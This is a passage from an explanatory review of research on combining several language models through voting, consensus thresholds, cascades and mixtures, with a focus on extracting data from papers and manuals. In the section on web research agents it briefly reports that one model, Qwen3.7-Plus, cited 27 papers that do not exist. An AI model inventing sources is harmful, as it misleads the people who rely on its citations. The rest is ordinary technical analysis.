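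The three leading models (GPT-5.5, Gemini and Opus) got 97.1% of the binding constants right and the other four got 93.0%, but the models identified the troponin preparation correctly in only 80.7% of cases. A constant assigned to the wrong preparation would look normal in the finished table.

The models also failed on different papers. On one paper from 1987, Opus scored 0% and Kimi 94.3%. On another from the same year, Gemini scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Voting across models might have recovered many of these values, but Romanov and colleagues report only votes among runs of the same model for this experiment. Voting across models might still have left some errors. Two of the papers were available only as scanned images, in which text recognition corrupted the exponents, and that could cause errors in several models at once.

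Extraction got much worse when models also had to find the papers. In a separate test of web research agents, the best one, Opus 4.8, found an average of 53.7% of the review's 19 sources, with a range of 37% to 74% across five runs. Even pooled, the runs recovered only 39.9% of the values. Of the 60 different papers that Qwen3.7-Plus cited, 27 didn't exist.

### Judging ten papers against 23 criteria

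Romanov and colleagues did test voting across models on a different task. The same seven models read ten papers about brain organoids, small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Each model had to determine whether each paper addressed each of 23 published reporting criteria, such as how many organoids to sample from each batch. Two reviewers with PhD-level training assessed the same 230 combinations of paper and criterion.

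The two reviewers agreed with each other on 79.1% of the 230 judgements. The models agreed with a reviewer about as often, 81.1% of the time on average. The vote comparisons use only the judgements on which both reviewers agreed, about 182 in total.

| Votes | Agreement with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Five runs of one model | 89.2% |
| One run from each of three models | 92.1% |
| One run from each of five models | 93.3% |

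Running one model repeatedly made almost no difference, as expected if its errors are highly correlated from run to run. Using five models instead of one run of one model added 4.1 points, or seven or eight judgements. This gain is useful, but it was measured on only ten papers, which the researchers picked by hand. Each model also used a prompt it had written itself, so some of the gain may come from combining different prompts rather than different models.

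Leaving out the judgements on which the reviewers disagreed makes the task easier. The reviewers agreed on only half of the judgements about how well papers reported the organoids' function, so the other half don't count towards the scores. The excluded judgements are probably the ones on which a person would most want a second opinion.

The split among a model's five runs was a good warning of error:

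| Split among five runs of one model | Majority matches the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

A 3–2 majority was right barely more than half the time, so the engineer should look up any item with such a split. The table and the overall agreement of 89.2% imply that about one answer in eight was split, and that these answers contained a little under half of the errors. Reviewing only the split answers would therefore find errors efficiently, but it would miss the more than half that were in unanimous answers. These splits were among reruns, and a 4–1 split among five different models could be stronger or weaker evidence.

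Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least consistent model, giving five identical answers on only 81.7% of the judgements, but its majority answers matched the reviewers 91.8% of the time, which was better than average. Only Opus 4.7 pointed out, without being asked, that one of the ten papers was a concept paper and an unusual fit for the task, a warning that majority voting would have discarded.

### Two models in place of two reviewers

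A systematic review combines the results of all the relevant studies on a question. To reduce mistakes, two people usually extract the data independently and then resolve their disagreements. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) imitated this process with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Both models are long out of date, but newer systems use the same basic design.

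GPT-4 Turbo and Claude extracted 23 variables from 22 publications about ten clinical trials. Five of the publications served to develop the prompts, and the other 17 formed the test set. The models gave the same answer for 342 of the 391 test items (87%), and 94% of those answers were right. On the 49 items where they disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning of errors, but neither model was accurate enough on these items to settle it.

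Khan and colleagues then showed each model the other's answers to the 49 disputed items and asked for a critique. The models now agreed on 25 of the items, and 76% of those answers were right. This is much higher than either model's original accuracy on the disputed items, but much lower than the 94% accuracy of answers on which they had agreed independently.

The value of the critique depends on the cost of human review. If a person correctly resolved all 49 disagreements, about 20 errors would remain among the 342 agreed items. The critique would leave only 24 items to check, but accepting the 25 new agreements would add about six errors. For a clinical database, avoiding those errors seems worth 25 extra checks.

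*Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compares ways of combining models' answers on a related task. The models screened abstracts for 28 medical reviews, deciding which papers to include, rather than extracting data. Averaging three models' independent scores worked best overall, ahead of debate and of a larger model that judged between the answers. Debate helped the weaker models most.

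Newer extraction systems often use disagreement to decide what people should check. In *EviSearch* (2026), three agents each read a clinical trial publication in a different way and fill in the same table. A fourth agent extracts the values itself before it compares the three agents' answers, which should make it less likely to simply adopt one of them. The system sends a person the cells on which its agents disagree.

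But people may also need to check some of the values on which models agree. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), three models together extracted results from 30 cancer trials, with three rounds of correction. Most errors in the high-confidence values involved two known risk patterns in the sources. When people also reviewed the values with those risks, accuracy on high-confidence values rose to as much as 97%. The engineer could similarly check every interval from a smudged page, even if all her models agree on it.

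*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, used two models to extract data and a third to decide the 1,521 fields on which they disagreed. According to the review, this number doesn't measure accuracy, and two models don't count as two independent human extractors.

### Leaving difficult items undecided

A panel can also be allowed to give no answer. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, tested this on 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials in rheumatology. Eight small open models classified each treatment as a drug or something else and extracted the number of patients. The researchers tried all combinations of three to seven models with different agreement thresholds, and left an item undecided if too few models gave the same answer.

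The table shows the drug classification results. The figures for panels are medians over all combinations of that size, and the last two columns are calculated by multiplying the medians.

| Method | Accuracy on decided items | Undecided | Right, share of all | Wrong, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 models | 92.9% | 0.2% | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| 3 of 3 models | 98.2% | 23.9% | 74.7% | 1.4% |
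| 3 of 4 models | 96.2% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 4 of 5 models | 97.8% | 13.4% | 84.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 94.7% | 0% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| One human reviewer | 89.4% | 0% | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| Two reviewers and an adjudicator | 96.3% | 0% | 96.3% | 3.7% |

Courvoisier and colleagues conclude that several panels outperformed both the human team and the large models. This comparison favours the panels, because they could skip difficult items, while the humans and the large models had to answer every one. Llama 3.3 70B alone gave more right answers than any panel in the table, though the panels with strict thresholds gave fewer wrong ones.

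The main benefit is that people have less to read. If a human team handled the 13.4% of abstracts that the 4-of-5 rule leaves undecided and got 90% of them right, the combined accuracy would be about 96.8%. That is roughly the same as when the team reads everything, with less than a seventh of the reading.

Extracting patient numbers was easier. The 4-of-5 rule was right on 99.2% of the items it decided and left 10.1% undecided. Some abstracts gave only the size of each treatment group, so reviewers had to add the numbers. Individual humans were 23 points less accurate on these abstracts than on those that gave the total. Individual models lost 3 to 6 points, and agreement between models reduced the loss to less than one point.

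Weak models reduced the share of abstracts the panels decided, but barely reduced the panels' accuracy. One model classified only 64.2% of the treatments correctly, but the other models seldom shared its mistakes, so few of these mistakes reached the threshold. With the 4-of-5 rule, panels of more accurate models decided about 90% of the abstracts, and panels of less accurate models about 80%. Requiring all five models to agree lowered these shares to 70% and nearly 40%. If the threshold is high, including a poor model will therefore mostly add manual checks.

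*Automated structured data extraction from intraoperative echocardiography reports using large language models* shows the same trade-off. Five open models extracted three measures of heart function from 600 heart ultrasound reports written during surgery. When all five agreed on an item, they were correct 99.4% of the time for the pre-operation part of the report and 97.9% for the post-operation part. A plurality vote, which takes the most common answer, extracted the most data, with a raw accuracy of 96.1% and 93.7% for the two parts.

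The best threshold can also lie between a majority and unanimity. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five models checked whether facts in summaries of cancer research matched the original abstracts. Their combined verdicts were closest to those of human experts when four of the five had to accept a fact.

*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* found that requiring all models to agree improved the accuracy of automatic screening decisions on six datasets, but saved less work than a majority vote. *SciLitBench* (2026) instead chose lenient thresholds, because a missed paper is lost to the review. One setting found every relevant paper, but only 27.5% of the papers it kept were relevant. Accepting a loss of up to 2% of the relevant papers raised precision to 41.1%. But thresholds can't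 help much if the models make the same mistakes. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found high agreement between models but low correctness, and concluded that combining them offered little benefit.

### Missing values and better prompts

For full papers, the main problem is often that models leave values out. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) had three models extract data from 58 clinical trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. Missing values made up 87.8% of the errors, and incorrect values made up 10.3%. The rest were wrong units or overly general answers.

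The researchers tried four approaches: a general prompt, a second pass in which the model reviewed its own answers, a merged version of the three models' answers, and a prompt tailored to each medical topic. For the merged version, Gemini combined the lists without seeing the papers. It kept any value that two models agreed on, and if all three differed, it took the one with the highest stated confidence. The table shows the results for statistical data, which were the hardest to extract.

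| Model and method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 85.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok-3, general prompt | 93.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, general prompt | 91.1% | 44.5% |
| All three merged | 90.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored prompt | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Grok-3, tailored prompt | 92.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, tailored prompt | 95.2% | 76.0% |

Merging the models' answers raised coverage by 5.9 points and precision by 2.0 points over the average model, across all types of data. But for each of the three types (statistical results, quality assessments and basic study information), a single model had higher precision and coverage than the merged answers. When the models reviewed their own answers, their coverage rose by only 1.8 points.

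Tailored prompts raised coverage by an average of 14.8 points and lowered precision by only 0.8 points. Part of the gain in coverage probably comes from telling the models what to look for, since the tailored prompts named the outcomes that each review had used, and the reference data contained only those outcomes. The gain is just as useful to the engineer, because she also knows which intervals she wants. Li and colleagues merged only the answers to the general prompt, so their results don't show whether merging would also improve the answers to tailored prompts.

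The prompts in Romanov and colleagues' study had a similarly large effect. In a test on eight of the papers about calcium binding, each model wrote three prompts and merged them into one. The merged prompts covered more of the expert prompt's 38 components than the average draft, but all seven models extracted less accurately with them than with the expert's prompt. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%, a drop about five times as large as its gain from voting over five runs. Gemini's accuracy fell by 32.5 percentage points after it failed to run the web searches meant to inform its prompt.

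*EviStreams* (2026), which covers 125 studies from four medical reviews, also finds that describing the required fields in detail is the most effective improvement. It refined the descriptions on papers from the same reviews that it used for testing, so the gain could be smaller on a new review. For the same reason, an engineer should test her prompt on manuals that she didn't use to write it.

More recent studies confirm that a model can have high precision and still miss many items. *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026) used a single model to extract the names of cohorts, which are groups of people that researchers follow over time. On 176 records where two human raters agreed, the model invented no names but missed 23.1% of the real ones.

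A majority vote can slightly increase omissions. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) used a vote to combine several models' descriptions of a complicated type of laser. The vote had higher precision than the best single model but slightly lower coverage, because a majority with the wrong answer sometimes outvoted a model that had found the right one.

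Consensus loses little when the models miss different things. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) had three models decide which of 294 sentences from scientific papers contained a claim. Only 2 of the 113 claims were missed by all three models, and only 2 of the 181 other sentences were wrongly accepted by all three. The majority vote agreed with the human labels slightly better than any single model did (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.75). A much smaller model trained on the majority's labels reached 0.81. These differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that votes can provide cheap training data for a model that costs less to run.

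Combining different kinds of models may help for the same reason. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) looked for unexpected growths in radiology reports. It combined four large language model setups with two smaller models trained for the task. The smaller models missed more cases but raised fewer false alarms. A majority vote of all six reached an average F1 score of 0.902, higher than any of them alone.

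### Errors in the human answers

Agreement between models can also reveal errors in the reference data. In Romanov and colleagues' first experiment, almost all the models gave answers that differed from certain values in the published 2006 table. The table had a wrong conversion factor, an incorrect temperature, and magnesium concentrations assigned to the wrong measurements. The researchers corrected these errors before scoring the models. The differences also suggest that the models extracted at least those values from the papers instead of reproducing the table from memory.

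Such errors are common. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a study of 201 systematic reviews of side effects, 85.1% of which contained at least one extraction error. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports a manual review of routine radiation oncology data, which found that about 7.5% of the values were wrong. A model that copied every value correctly from the medical notes would therefore have scored about 92.5% against the routine data.

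Models that agree with each other but disagree with a human are often wrong. Courvoisier and colleagues asked another reviewer to check the abstracts on which at least four models gave the same answer and the human team gave a different one. The reviewer sided with the models in 38 of 88 cases for drug classification and in 18 of 45 for patient numbers. Because the original human answer was right more often than not, the program should send such conflicts to a person instead of overruling the human answer.

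This kind of check also favours the models, because it corrects human errors where the models gave a different answer, but not errors that both made. The reviewer in Courvoisier and colleagues' study could also read the models' explanations, which may have influenced some decisions. A fairer check would include a random sample of answers on which the models and humans agree.

*Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's answers with human answers to 17 questions about 187 papers on AI in medical education. The answers differed on 24.2% of the 3,179 items, mostly in interpretation or detail. The model's answers were inaccurate on 1.5% of items, and the human answers on 4.4%. Another language model helped to find these errors, but the search covered only the items where the answers differed. Both error rates could therefore be higher, because errors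 shared by the model and the human were not counted.

Published reference data can also end up in a model's training data. GPT-5 matched the human answers better than the other models did on several questions, but Long and colleagues suspect that its training data included the published review and its data, so they excluded it from further analysis. The engineer can avoid this problem by testing models on manuals without published answers.

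### Running the whole panel again

Very few studies have measured whether a panel's merged output is stable. Romanov et al. measured the accuracy of votes and the stability of individual models, but not the stability of the votes. Li et al. measured accuracy on all items, while Khan et al. and Courvoisier et al. concentrated on items where the models agreed. The heart ultrasound study reports both.

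Long and colleagues ran a complete ensemble twice. In each round, five copies of GPT-4o-mini answered every question about every paper, and another model compared the five answers and wrote a consolidated one. On average, the two sets of consolidated answers agreed with each other more than with the human answers. They reported no comparable figure for two single runs, so we can't tell how much of this stability came from combining five answers.

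The consolidated answers weren't significantly closer to the human ones than those from a single run. The ensemble was more useful for finding ambiguous questions. Its two rounds agreed well on titles and aims, but less well on questions that called for interpretation, such as why a study had used AI. The model and the humans disagreed on mostly the same questions (the correlation was 0.85), and two groups of human reviewers also disagreed on them. The engineer could therefore run her questions twice on a few manuals and rewrite any questions that get different answers before anyone checks the results.

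This ensemble used five copies of one model, so it did not test how stable a panel of different models would be. Romanov and colleagues' data would allow such a test because they include five runs from each of seven models, enough to form five separate panels with one run per model. Comparing the panels' merged tables would show whether voting across models stabilizes the 19.2% of values that changed when a single model read the same paper again.

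## Several models compared with one

Running a group of models costs more than running one model once, so the group should beat the best single model that the engineer could have used for the same money, as well as its own average member. Few studies make that comparison, and the results depend heavily on which models are in the group and how a program combines their answers.

### What makes a comparison fair

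A fair test gives the single model the same budget as the group. If five models each answer once, the single model should get five attempts, and a call that merges answers counts as an attempt. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, allowed four calls per method. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 77.3% by voting on four of its own answers and 78.3% by writing three answers and merging them in a fourth call. Merging therefore gained 1 point over voting, but the gain would have looked larger against a single answer, which solved 76.5%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that two methods in which a small model criticizes and revises its own work scored lower than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

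A group of models should be compared with the best single model, tested both with one run and with repeated runs that use the group's whole budget. The group has to beat the repeated runs to show that using different models helps, because it could beat one run just by making more calls.

Researchers should also choose the models using questions that are not in the final test. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 80% and err independently. On a test of 100 questions, each score will typically be off by about 4 points by chance, so the highest of the five will average nearly 85%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by almost 5 points on average. Choosing a group this way is riskier, because five models can form 26 groups of two or more.

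### When a group beats its best member

Till and colleagues come closest to meeting all of these conditions. They gave 15 models questions from 11 tasks, including school mathematics, graduate science, common misconceptions and eight academic subjects. Each group of models voted with about 40 responses per question, and each member also answered alone with the same number of responses.

The strictest baseline was the highest score any member achieved alone. Till and colleagues identified the best member from the test results, which favours the single model because a user wouldn't know in advance which member would score highest. They selected the groups using the models' scores on ten other subjects. "Strong" groups averaged at least 70% on those subjects, and in "similar" groups the scores had a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

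They also tested whether they could detect wrong answers from the entropy of the pooled answers, which is higher when the answers vary more. AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one. AURAC is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the program withholds more and more of the uncertain ones. The last three columns give the share of groups that beat their best member.

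| Groups | Number | Average change in accuracy | Accuracy | AUROC | AURAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and strong | 586 | +1.3% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Similar | 928 | +1.2% | 90% | 68% | 98% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.4% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Random | 1,000 | +0.2% | 66% | 8% | 59% |

Well-matched groups usually beat their best member, but only slightly. The changes are relative, so a gain of 1.3% raises a score of 75% to about 76%. Similar, strong groups gained 3.7% over their median member and 9.7% over their weakest, so the benefit is larger for someone who can't tell which model is best. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 586 groups draw on the same 15 models and share many members.

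Adding weak models mainly made errors harder to detect. Their outputs often differ from the correct answer, which raises the entropy of right answers as well as wrong ones. A pair of weak models, Command Light and MythoMax, had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for MythoMax alone. However, answers on which the pair agreed almost completely were more reliable than those MythoMax gave consistently on its own, so a weak partner can still be useful to an engineer who wants only the most reliable answers. Combining some strong models with much weaker ones even improved accuracy on the same total budget.

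Sharing the budget among several models can also save money, because calls to cheap models replace some calls to the most expensive one. In the group of models that Till and colleagues present as typical, voting was cheaper and more accurate than repeatedly sampling the strongest member. It still needed many calls per question, and collecting all the responses for the study cost about $1,000.

The models are older and smaller than today's, with at most 141 billion parameters. They include Llama 3 70B and the 6-billion-parameter Command Light. In a more recent test by Romanov and colleagues, five different models also beat five runs of a single model, but on Colombian law a vote among 15 models of uneven ability did worse than the best model alone.

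### Rerouting questions to a second model

Another option is to call a second model only when the first model's answer seems uncertain. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) tests this in a system that builds and queries knowledge graphs on a single consumer graphics card.

For extraction, the system uses one model, Gemma 4, which reads a text and picks the relation between two named entities from a list of 96. On 500 examples, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.70 after Jourlin rewrote the prompt and let the scoring program accept synonyms. Some of that gain comes from lenient scoring, because one group of "synonyms" includes both "located in" and "contains", which are opposites. The system also turned 80% of 200 questions into correct database queries, though a language model had written 180 of them. On 50 questions about the graph, its answers scored 0.96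 for faithfulness to the graph's contents.

The experiments with several models test question answering, not extraction. They use 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer requires at least two facts. Jourlin attributes about half of the questions that no model solved to obscure facts missing from the models' training data, so recall of that data seems to have been important.

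| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on HotpotQA | 40.6% |
| Small model plus a vote of eight others | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, one answer | 46.2% |
| Phi-4, vote of three answers | 48.2% |
| Phi-4, vote of five answers | 49.6% |
| Phi-4, with a random 45% of questions rerouted to GPT-OSS | 52.4% |
| Phi-4, with the 45% of lowest agreement rerouted to GPT-OSS | 55.2% |
| At least one of Phi-4 and GPT-OSS correct (oracle score) | 58.8% |

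Jourlin concludes from the 44.6% score that a vote across models is worse than Phi-4 alone, which scored 46.2%. But the numbers fit a vote on only 181 of the 500 questions, those that the small model got wrong however many examples it had trained on. Of the 223 correct answers, 203 are the small model's own and 20 come from the vote. The small model's other 116 errors never went to a vote, so the comparison with Phi-4 isn't a fair test of voting. On the 181 hard questions alone, the vote still did badly, getting 20 right compared with 24 for Phi-4 and 32 for GPT-OSS.

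The rerouting method, often called a cascade, works as follows:

1. Phi-4 answers the question five times.
2. If at least four answers agree, the program accepts that answer.
3. Otherwise, GPT-OSS answers five times, and its most common answer replaces Phi-4's.

The cascade gained 9 points over a single answer from Phi-4. Repeating Phi-4 accounts for 3.4 of those points, and sending a random 45% of the questions to GPT-OSS accounts for another 2.8. Choosing those questions by agreement instead of at random adds the last 2.8, the only part of the gain that shows the value of agreement as a signal.

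Jourlin doesn't report how GPT-OSS does alone on all 500 questions, which is the most important baseline. The random rerouting result gives an estimate. If Phi-4 is right on 49.6% of the questions it keeps and the mixture reaches 52.4%, GPT-OSS must be right on about 56% of the questions it receives. Asking GPT-OSS every question five times might therefore do as well as the cascade with fewer calls, since the cascade averages 7.3 per question (5 + 0.454 × 5). Jourlin gives the cascade's relative cost as 12, which roughly covers the five Phi-4 calls and seems to leave out GPT-OSS.

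The reported standard deviations don't show that the cascade is more stable than a single model. The cascade's score had a standard deviation of 0.003 over three runs, which Jourlin calls ten times lower than the 0.032 over five runs of voting with GPT-OSS. But the cascade's figure comes from all 500 questions and GPT-OSS's from the 181 hard ones. They correspond to about 1.5 and 6 questions, so much of the difference comes from the size of the question sets. Phi-4 voting alone on the hard questions had a deviation of 0.008, which is also about 1.5 questions.

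### The agreement paradox

Jourlin also reports an "agreement paradox", in which strong agreement among a model's answers is a sign of hallucination. The evidence comes from five GPT-OSS answers to each of the 181 hard questions.

| Largest number of matching answers | Questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 84 | 21.4% |
| 2 or 3 | 74 | 31.1% |
| 1 (all different) | 23 | 4.3% |

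If this held generally, the engineer should distrust the items on which her runs agree. But the first two rows show 18 correct answers out of 84 and 23 out of 74, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

The choice of questions alone could also create the pattern. Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each, and a researcher then keeps only the questions that another model got wrong.

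| Questions | Model's answers agree | Model's answers are split |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 63 of 70 correct (90%) | 12 of 30 correct (40%) |
| The 31 that the other model got wrong | 3 of 10 correct (30%) | 7 of 21 correct (33%) |

In this invented example, agreement between the models is strong evidence that an answer is right across all the questions, but weak evidence that it is wrong in the selected set. The selection removes most of the easy questions, which both models get right, and keeps the questions on which they share a misconception. Jourlin's hard questions are similarly unrepresentative. A vote of five Phi-4 answers was right on 14% of them but on about 70% of the other 319 questions.

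Studies without this selection find the usual pattern, that answers with more agreement are more often right. In Romanov and colleagues' test on brain organoid papers, unanimous runs matched the reviewers far more often than split ones did. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times. Right answers had more agreement than wrong ones in about 90% of pairwise comparisons (an AUC of 0.899).

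Jourlin's cascade also relies on agreement as a sign that an answer is correct, since it accepts the answers on which Phi-4 agrees and reroutes the rest. Selection and chance are enough to explain the paradox, but only the accuracy at each level of agreement on all 500 questions would settle whether they do. Agreement is still much weaker evidence of a correct answer on questions that models usually get wrong.

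### Repeated samples of the best model

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) popularized a method in which several models propose answers and another model combines them into one. It reported that using a larger number of different models improved the results. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the different models with repeated samples from the best one, a method they called Self-MoA.

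On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges replies to everyday requests, the best of six models had a win rate of 53.1%. Mixing all six raised it to 59.1%, and combining six samples of the best model raised it to 65.7%. A second experiment used three models, one good at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics. On every task, six samples of the best model for that task beat all 13 mixtures.

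This second comparison favours Self-MoA, because the researchers knew from the test scores which model was best at each task. When a single model had to handle all three tasks, two of the 13 mixtures beat repeated samples from that model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. In their statistical analysis, the models' average accuracy influenced the result more than the diversity of their answers did. For example, after 30 samples from one model, adding a second model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

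Results from 2026 suggest that whether several models beat one depends on how similar they are in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 current models. On hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. But among six models of similar accuracy, combining three different models beat combining three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Chen repeated this comparison with 60 random divisions of the data, and the mixture was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. On a set of mathematics problems, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports larger gains on formal logic, where mixtures of at least four agents beat the same number of agents all using the best single model, by up to 14 points.

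How answers are combined also matters. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared teams of three on 42 open-ended tasks, such as debugging code, writing fiction and analysing policy. The table shows how often judges preferred the team's output to a single answer from Claude Opus, with 50% meaning no difference. In the first two rows, the original judges had also selected the team's output, so the researchers repeated the comparison with independent judges.

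| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; judges select the best answer | 81% | 61% |
| Three answers from Opus; judges select the best | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; the three vote for the best | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; another model writes a synthesis | 18% | 31% |

Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that Self-MoA won in 2025 because a synthesis wastes the advantage of a mixed team. They derive a threshold for when a mixed team is worthwhile. Applied to accuracy, it is the share of the gap between the members' average and the oracle score that a method must recover to beat the best model:

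threshold = (best model − average) / (oracle score − average)

If the models average 70%, the best one scores 80% and the oracle score is 90%, a method that combines them has to recover half of the gap between the average and the oracle score to match the best model. On Colombian law, the vote recovered 41% of this gap, but matching the best model required 67%.

The formula assumes that repeated samples from one model are too alike for choosing among them to help, which conflicts with the large gain from six samples on AlpacaEval. The independent judges also declared a tie in all 756 comparisons involving three Opus answers, even though the tasks included stories and poems, so they may have missed real differences. Preferences about essays and designs are also weak evidence of whether a maintenance interval is right.

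On 17 of the 330 mathematics problems in a larger test by Chen, all 67 models were wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved them. At least one model was right on every multiple-choice graduate science question, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same 10. Extraction usually has no options to guess from, so multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often at least one model in a group has the right answer.

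Chen also tested four programs meant to predict from the question alone which model would be right. They did almost no better than always using the best model, and one of them, a language model, picked that model every time. Agreement between answers was more useful. Sending Claude Opus 4.8 the questions on which GPT-5-nano's five answers disagreed gave accuracy 11 points higher than sending it the same number of questions chosen at random.

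### What each option costs

Suppose the engineer divides her manuals into 100 sections. Each call sends 4,000 tokens of text and instructions and returns 200. Her usual model takes 10 seconds per section, and four others take 8, 12, 15 and 30 seconds. In the last plan, her usual model processes each section twice, and the 12-second model processes the 20 sections where the two runs gave different results.

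| Plan | Calls | Tokens | Average delay per section, calls in turn | Average delay per section, calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | 420,000 | 10 s | 10 s |
| Five runs of one model | 500 | 2,100,000 | 50 s | 10 s |
| Five models, one run each | 500 | 2,100,000 | 75 s | 30 s |
| Two runs, then a second model if they disagree | 220 | 924,000 | 22.4 s | 12.4 s |

Running five models once each uses as many tokens as running one model five times, but the program has to wait for the slowest model, as *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out. Loading the models also takes time if the engineer runs them on their own hardware. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models. On a single GPU, the five models took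 60% longer. With five GPUs, the times were about equal, but the five models needed more memory.

The last plan costs less than half as much as five runs, but it can't correct an error that the usual model makes twice. Using two different models for the first readings would expose more of these errors for the same number of initial calls. It would also produce more disagreements, so the program would reroute more sections.

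Rerouting saves the most when the first model is cheap. If a call costs *c* for the cheap model and *C* for the strong one, the average cost per section is

k × c + p × C

where *k* is the number of cheap calls and *p* is the share of sections that go to the strong model. With five cheap calls at a twentieth of the strong model's price and 30% of sections rerouted, the cost is 0.25C + 0.30C, or 55% of what the strong model would charge to read everything once. If both models cost the same, rerouting can never be cheaper than one run of the stronger model.

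### Working with several providers

Using five companies' models means sending the manuals to five companies. If the manuals are confidential, the engineer has to check what each company stores, for how long, and whether it may use the text for training. The strictest customer contract may rule out some of the companies. An intermediary that offers many models through one account simplifies billing, but it is one more company that handles the text. Running open models locally avoids sending the manuals to any of them, and Jourlin's two-model cascade needed only 14 gigabytes of graphics memory.

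A panel also changes more often than a single model. If each of five providers replaces its model twice a year, the panel changes about every five weeks. A new version may be more accurate and still make the vote less reliable, for example if it shares another member's mistakes or writes units differently. The engineer should request dated versions where she can, and rerun a fixed set of checked sections before she accepts a replacement. She may also have to adjust the weights and thresholds.

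To audit an interval later, she needs the exact model version, prompt, date and unedited reply for every vote, and the rule used to combine the votes. Five models produce 500 replies for her 100 sections, compared with 100 from a single model. If she uses rerouting, she should also keep the first model's rejected answers.
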